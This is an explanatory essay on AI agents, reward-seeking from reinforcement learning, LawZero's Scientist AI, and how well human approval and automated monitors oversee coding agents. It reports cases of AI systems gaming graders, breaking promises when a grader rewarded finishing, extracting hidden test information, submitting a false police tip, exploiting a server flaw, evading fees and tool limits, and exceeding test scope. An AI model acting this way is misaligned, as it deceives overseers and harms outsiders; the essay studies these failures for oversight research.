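Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, argued in 2023 that most of an AI agent's intelligence comes from a part that isn't an agent. His essay, *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, compares a text predictor to a forklift, which has no aims of its own but lets an ordinary person lift more than a champion weightlifter. The predictor could add intelligence to a person or a program in the same way. In his example of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, Barak attributed 99.9% of the computing to the predictor and the rest to the further training and instructions that made it trade.

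Prediction is an efficient way to learn because the model gets feedback on every token. A document of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 chances to compare its prediction with the right answer. An attempt at a programming task might also be 10,000 tokens long but produce only one piece of feedback, which is whether the program passed its tests.

Barak also argued that a model can't take 3.6 trillion training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. If every reward took one second, the steps would take about 114,000 years in sequence, but a million copies running in parallel would finish in about 42 days. Waiting is therefore a smaller obstacle in software, where developers can run many copies at once, than in work such as farming, where a result might take months.

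His figure of 99.9% is out of date. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending more than a tenth as much computing on the later stages of training its V3.2 model as on pretraining, the initial stage of predicting text. The same year, xAI said it had used reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining for Grok 4. If the two stages use equal amounts of computing, prediction accounts for about half the total, though companies rarely publish enough detail to work out the exact share. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that leading companies are continuing to scale up reinforcement learning "massively".

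A training stage's share of the computing doesn't measure how much ability it adds. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model has already learned from predicting text, because a model that produced random text would almost never fix a program and so would have almost no successes to learn from. This supports Barak's view that most of the ability comes from prediction. But a model might write a programming language fluently and still stop at the first error message. A relatively small amount of further training could teach it to use the message and try again, and it might then complete most long tasks instead of failing them.

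Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a tool. They can have a model attempt thousands of mathematics problems, check its answers automatically and reward the correct ones. This makes the model a better adviser on mathematics without giving it access to anything outside the computer. A highly capable tool therefore seems possible wherever people can easily check answers. Tools will probably fall furthest behind agents in long tasks that depend on how the world responds, where Gwern's claim that agency improves learning is strongest.

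Barak expected people to build agents on top of predictors. Since many agents could share the same predictor, he thought a world of many competing agents was more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though not necessarily safer. He didn't argue that people should always stay in the loop, or that tools would bring the same economic benefits as agents. One reader replied that predictors were very easy to turn into agents and that competition encouraged people to do it. Barak accepted that this was possible, so they mostly disagreed about how much it matters where the intelligence comes from.

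### How reinforcement learning can change a model's aims

Reinforcement learning may also affect what a model tries to do. The automated program that scores its attempts, called a grader, is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. A model might learn either to do what they want or to work out what the grader will reward. These usually lead to the same behaviour, because developers try to build graders that reward the right behaviour.

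Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They then changed what each version believed about its grader by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides.

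They made two copies of each version. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one way of writing code, such as single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. A model that follows the grader will use single quotation marks more often in the first case than in the second. In simplified form, the measure is:

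gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the preferences are reversed)

A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader. The second party is necessary because, in early trials, models often assumed that others shared a preference when the documents described only one party's. A model might then use single quotation marks because it assumed its users liked them too.

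Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method correctly identified that party for each model on short programming tasks. They then tested o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks and found that it increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

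In the most worrying test, the model had promised a supervisor something and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set, their preferences were swapped.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
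|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the later version believed the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents. It became mostly honest only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict. A model can therefore understand what its developers want, as the cauldron example suggests, and still do something else.

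These were unreleased versions of o3 without safety training, and the tests were mostly about coding, so the percentages don't apply to the models people use. But safety training might not solve the problem, because a model that follows the grader will behave honestly whenever it expects the grader to reward honesty, and so could pass the developers' tests for the wrong reason. Released models have also tried to game their scores. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR, which ran the evaluation, found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

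The study adds support for Karnofsky's later concern that flawed grading can teach an AI tool to deceive, even if the tool only answers questions. For instance, an AI medical adviser trained on cases that doctors have graded might learn to recommend whatever treatment the doctors will find convincing, even when it has information that points to a different one.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to avoid this problem by never training a model to achieve results in the world. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a "Scientist AI". Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. For example, in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

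LawZero intends to train the Predictor on text that separates facts from claims. Measurements and mathematical proofs count as facts. Most other text is recorded as something a particular person or organisation said at a particular time. If a company announces that its new drug works, the dataset records only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the drug works. LawZero wants the Predictor to explain why people write what they do instead of imitating them, so that it doesn't pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

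The target for these estimates comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose 30% of such drugs work, and companies announce success for 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. After an announcement, the probability that the drug works is:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.40

The announcement is therefore only weak evidence. Most real questions may depend on millions of facts, which makes an exact calculation impossible, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. A second component, the Explainer, would suggest intermediate statements relevant to the question. The Predictor would estimate the probability of each statement, and people could inspect this chain of reasoning.

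The most important rule, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, is that training must not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Otherwise the Predictor could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, as Yudkowsky warned in 2012. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and so make it fail. To prevent this, the training score depends only on a fixed set of past data. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but they can't choose between versions by how well each performs after release, such as by keeping whichever sold best.

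This restriction would slow learning from experience, but the system could still help choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system's estimates of uncertainty are enough to identify an informative test, which people could then carry out. They want Scientist AI to assist researchers, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more powerful AI safely.

### What LawZero has shown so far

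LawZero's main result is a mathematical safety argument, set out by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a Predictor with harmful hidden aims. Their central inequality is:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

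Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated false answers or very large errors. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards the effects of an answer. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper also specifies what a method for sorting facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't give a finished one. The argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by poor data, or people who misuse accurate predictions.

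The experimental evidence is much thinner. One study that LawZero lists among its research found that existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity. This finding is relevant to whether a model could tell that it is in training, but the study didn't test Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to check the assumptions behind the safety argument.

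In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of its Scientist AI. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, it remains unknown whether a Scientist AI could match the abilities of the leading models.

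### Building an agent from an honest predictor

A user could turn the Predictor into an agent with another short program:

```
repeat until the goal is achieved:
    for each action in suggested actions:
        score = Predictor("the goal will be achieved", if we take this action)
    run(the action with the highest score)
```

An ordinary language model could suggest the actions. The system as a whole would then pursue whatever goal the user typed in, even though the Predictor itself would have no goal. Tallinn put the same problem to Karnofsky in 2011, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor this way.

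Their answer is to put a guardrail between the Predictor and the outside world. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, the system would estimate the probability of serious harm if it went ahead, *p₁*, and if it did nothing, *p₀*. It would refuse if the difference between their log-odds exceeded a limit *α* set in advance:

log(*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)) − log(*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)) > *α*

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would withhold it.

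The same check could apply to agents from other companies. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor could estimate whether the patch would cause an outage before the agent installs it. LawZero's immediate goal is such a guardrail for existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

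LawZero could enforce a guardrail on its own servers, but someone who obtained a copy of the Predictor could run it without one. An honest Predictor might even make a malicious agent more effective by giving it more reliable forecasts.

An agent built this way would still have an advantage over one trained by reinforcement learning. Its goal would be written in the program, where an auditor could read it, and if LawZero's argument is right, the Predictor would add no hidden goal. The goal could still be badly chosen, and a high-scoring plan could have side effects that nobody asked the Predictor about. LawZero says its safety argument doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on the Predictor, and that it is researching how to extend the system to agents.

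## Does a person who approves each action prevent harm?

LawZero wants a machine to check what AI agents do, but many agents have relied on approval prompts that leave the checking to users. A prompt prevents harm only if the user notices that something is wrong. Psychologists were studying how often people notice problems long before AI agents existed.

### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant can make the remaining human tasks more difficult. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

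Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that watching it doesn't maintain. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has watched the system for a long time may have become a beginner again, yet they take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time.

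Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Operators at some plants had to write down readings to stay alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge considered another problem more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them. She called this "an impossible task" because the operator can't repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

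Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, having them practice on simulators, and designing computers to make decisions in a way people can follow, even if that is less efficient. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice, but the expense is hard to justify for a skill they almost never use.

Bainbridge was writing about people with too little to do. A coding agent can instead keep its user busy by asking for approval dozens of times an hour, nearly always for harmless actions. Clicking "yes" can then become as automatic as copying down a reading.

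### Following a machine that is wrong

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required a response.

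Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
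| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average they underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

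The students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses when it was right and losing about 6 when it was wrong. Even so, the trade magazine Aviation Today (2000) said the results should cause alarm about the design of modern cockpits. The aid was worth having if all mistakes were equally serious, but not if mistakes on the 12 events it got wrong were more than about twice as serious as the others. An approval prompt is meant to catch the machine's own errors, and the students with the aid did worse when the aid was wrong.

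Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated system's wrong instructions and to overlook events it had missed. Training that warned people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the system had missed.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays and tried to make some of them feel more accountable, with no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable made them careful, since careful pilots may feel more accountable. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which reviewers face no consequences for mistakes.

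Research on AI advice up to 2023 had similarly mixed results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. These experiments predate agents that work for hours, so they are weak evidence about approving an agent's actions.

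### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested approval prompts before it made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

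Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how the two kinds of review overlapped:

| | The check blocked the command | The check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the same commands were easiest for both to detect.

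Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like an effect of repetition, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Repetition can't be the whole problem, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command.

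With a sample this large, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It matters more that the testers may not have behaved as they would at work, since they weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose from a mistake. A programmer who could lose a month's work might read the commands more carefully. But even if real users were three times as likely to refuse, they would still approve 59% of the dangerous commands.

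Anthropic also sells the alternative, and benefits if customers let its agent run longer without interruption. Its comparison omits how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been useless. An independent repeat of the experiment should measure both how many harmful commands are allowed and how many harmless ones are refused.

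Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among auto mode sessions, 2.4% did. Unlike the testers, these users had something at stake. But people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval, so the difference doesn't show that auto mode prevented harm.

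Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible even though the testers did badly. Someone who expects one serious decision may pay more attention than someone answering their sixtieth prompt, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Refusing a command and refusing a plan

In real use, Claude Code's users reject 3% of the agent's requests to take a particular action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

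The most natural explanation is that people have more to contribute to a plan than to a single action. A programmer who can't tell whether a long command is safe can still tell whether the plan solves the right problem. As in Lee's factory example, the person may also know something that nobody told the AI. A plan also comes before most of the work, when changing course takes less effort.

People can also spend more time reviewing a plan than each separate action. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 100 prompts has spent over eight minutes on review without thinking hard about any of them. In the same time, they could read a short plan carefully and ask a question about it. Schulman's "leash" would similarly involve fewer but longer reviews.

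The rejection rates alone can't show that people review plans better, because a low rate can mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is nearly always right. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 proposed commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those ten, or 0.1%. A reviewer who caught dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers could reject 300 commands, or 3%, and still stop only one or two of the ten.

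A high rate is just as ambiguous. Users might reject a plan because they prefer a different database or want a shorter report. Such rejections make the result more useful to them, but don't show that they would notice a step that exposed their customers' data. To find out, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many people caught them, as Anthropic did with commands.

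Even a careful review of a plan can't catch a danger that appears later. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the original plan to share the report internally. Plan review therefore needs a second safeguard for when the agent departs from the plan, such as requiring it to ask again before sending data anywhere new.

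### What agents did with nobody at the prompt

Agents often improvise like this when something blocks their way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, or evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task.

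The best-known case doesn't fit that description well. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone.

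Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and said nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic said all the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

Nobody has repeated these tasks with a person approving each step, so the table gives judgements about whether a reviewer who reads every prompt would have helped.

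| What Claude did | What the reviewer would have to notice | Would an attentive reviewer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the police an invented tip | The words on the form | Almost certainly |
| Submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first | That the task ended before submission | Probably |
| Used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it | That the university hadn't allowed this | Probably, if they understood the commands |
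| Queried a state agency's database without paying the fee | That there was a fee, and how Claude had got access | Only if they knew about the fee |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool | That the short links evaded a limit | Probably not |

A reviewer with no expertise could have stopped the false tip by reading it. But they might have approved many harmless forms on random web pages before reaching that one. If they had been no more alert than Anthropic's testers, they would have approved the tip about six times out of seven. They might have done better, since a false statement about a murder is easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code.

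The server case would have been harder to catch because it developed in stages. Claude was trying to do a scientific analysis and couldn't reach a tool the university hosted. It found another way to read files on the server, used that to discover the flaw, and then ran its own commands. A scientist who saw each request separately might have thought Claude was just trying to get the tool working.

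A user's approval is a weak safeguard against actions that mainly harm outsiders, even when the user is paying attention. Users have less reason to stop an agent from avoiding a fee that someone else charges than to stop it from deleting their own files. Claude queried the state database during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, so the person best placed to refuse was also the one who needed the data. Some reviewers might have knowingly approved a workaround.

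A simple software block on all form submissions would have prevented the false tip without anyone having to watch. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. After finding these cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

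Restrictions can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given it access to the real internet. A human reviewer who believed the same thing would probably have approved the attacks, unless they recognised that a target was real.

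A reviewer would have had a better chance of preventing harm in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A reviewer who knew which systems were part of the test could have refused actions against anything else.

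But people can't read everything that agents do on this scale. To look for more incidents like the four security cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work. People can examine only the few cases that a machine selects, which again raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. Anthropic's earlier search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident, and the company found them only while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

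## Does competition take people out of the loop?

Gwern, and later Bengio and colleagues, expected competition to remove human checks on AI. This should appear early in coding agents, because programmers can turn the checks off by changing a setting and many work for firms with fast-moving rivals. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent they describe and decides what to publish.

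### How people supervise as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public interface, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may just be because people discovered that they could turn this off.

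Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between user messages. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

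But a typical session has about four turns, so if experienced users interrupted 9% of turns at random, about 69% of their sessions would have no interruptions. When people did interrupt, it was most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a harmful action. The interruptions are therefore evidence that people were still steering the work, but they are little evidence of whether people would catch something dangerous.

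Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that relies on asking for help gets it only with the problems it detects, as does a robotaxi that calls its remote staff.

On the public interface, about 73% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command) appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 of the nearly one million in the sample.

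Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The typical user was therefore closest to a collaborator, level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The sample excludes sessions started by other programs with nobody typing, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions overall than these averages suggest.

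People who knew more about the task delegated more of it. One message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. If a knowledgeable person really doubles the chance of success, a firm that removes that person will get worse results, and competition should favour keeping them. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

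### How approval stopped being the default

Many users had stopped approving individual actions well before Anthropic changed the default. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some of these commands run without asking, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic found that the share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

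On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. The agent still goes back to asking the user if the automated check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Large business customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans the following week.

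OpenAI had made a similar move in April. Users of its Codex agent previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and giving the agent full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. Sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

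The two companies also compete over whose automated review is safer. Anthropic commissioned a test of attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and included the results in its announcement. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that Anthropic's check still misses some dangerous commands. Competition may make automated review safer while also making human approval rarer.

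### What firms gain, and why some rehire

Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. If auto mode caused all of this, four programmers could do the work of five, and rivals would find that hard to ignore. But the adopters chose to switch, and they may already have been more productive or had more work suited to agents. If they were already submitting 20% more than other users, auto mode would have raised their submissions by only about 4% (1.25 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.04). More submissions also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

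People usually still review the result. At Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work in auto mode, overnight in Nuro's case, and engineers then check the finished code changes. The engineers now review the final product instead of each command, much as Lee proposed.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers other companies' use of Claude Code. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had little human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary short turns. This gap is partly due to how turns are defined, since a turn ends when the user steps in. Long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, while closely supervised ones added about 1,000. Jellyfish Research cautions that people may supervise more closely when the agent is struggling or when the task needs less code.

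None of these comparisons randomly assigned people to supervised or unsupervised agents. A useful trial would give similar teams the same work, let half of them skip approvals, and measure both the code produced and the faults found over the following months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little data even on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

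OpenAI's staff show how far use of agents can go when cost and training are hardly an obstacle. Codex, the company's coding agent, produced 99.8% of the text that AI generated for them, compared with 63% at outside organisations and 16.5% for individuals, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). These figures compare an agent with a chatbot and don't measure how closely people supervised the agent. They also overstate how often people use the agent, because it writes far more text per task than a chatbot does.

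Outside software, agents are less common and people seem to watch them more closely. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports a survey of 306 people who build agents, with 86 systems in use or on trial. Anthropic's summary of the paper is that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people. But the survey ran from July to October 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

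Some firms have brought people back after automating their work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, turned to human customer service staff again in 2025 after relying heavily on an AI chatbot. It found that it needed experts for complicated cases, according to Chum's *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) also lists the carmaker Ford among companies that took workers back when AI fell short of expectations.

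These cases show that competition can restore human work when a firm is harmed by its own bad automation. Klarna's customers, for example, notice poor service and can go elsewhere. But the experts who take over complicated cases don't check everything the chatbot tells other customers, so the company can rehire people without putting them back in the loop for routine decisions. Reversals are also more newsworthy than automation that works, so a handful of reported cases doesn't show how common they are.

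### The pull towards automating AI research

AI companies may gain more than other firms from removing human steps, because faster research also improves the AI that helps do it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. Human code review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading new code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

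Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. This makes it useful alongside human review, but it would be a poor replacement if people catch most of the bugs it misses.

People at Anthropic still choose most research directions, and the company has tested whether Claude could choose better. Researchers picked 129 moments at which a colleague had taken an unhelpful detour, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.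 A company that always followed the AI would therefore override many good human decisions. To avoid this, it would have to tell the two kinds of moment apart, which is the difficulty Shoresh and Loewenstein found with mixed chess teams.

Anthropic also had a group of agents work on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the result shows why a company would want to take people out of the middle of a project whose goal is easy to score.

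The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

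METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments too. He uses a simple model of progress:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling effective labour alone raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling computing power as well doubles the pace. If this is roughly right, removing people from the process would raise the pace less than it might seem, unless a company also had more chips for the extra experiments.

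METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. Anthropic therefore seems to have roughly doubled its pace with people still making the most important decisions. It is unknown how much more it could gain by taking people out of those decisions. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

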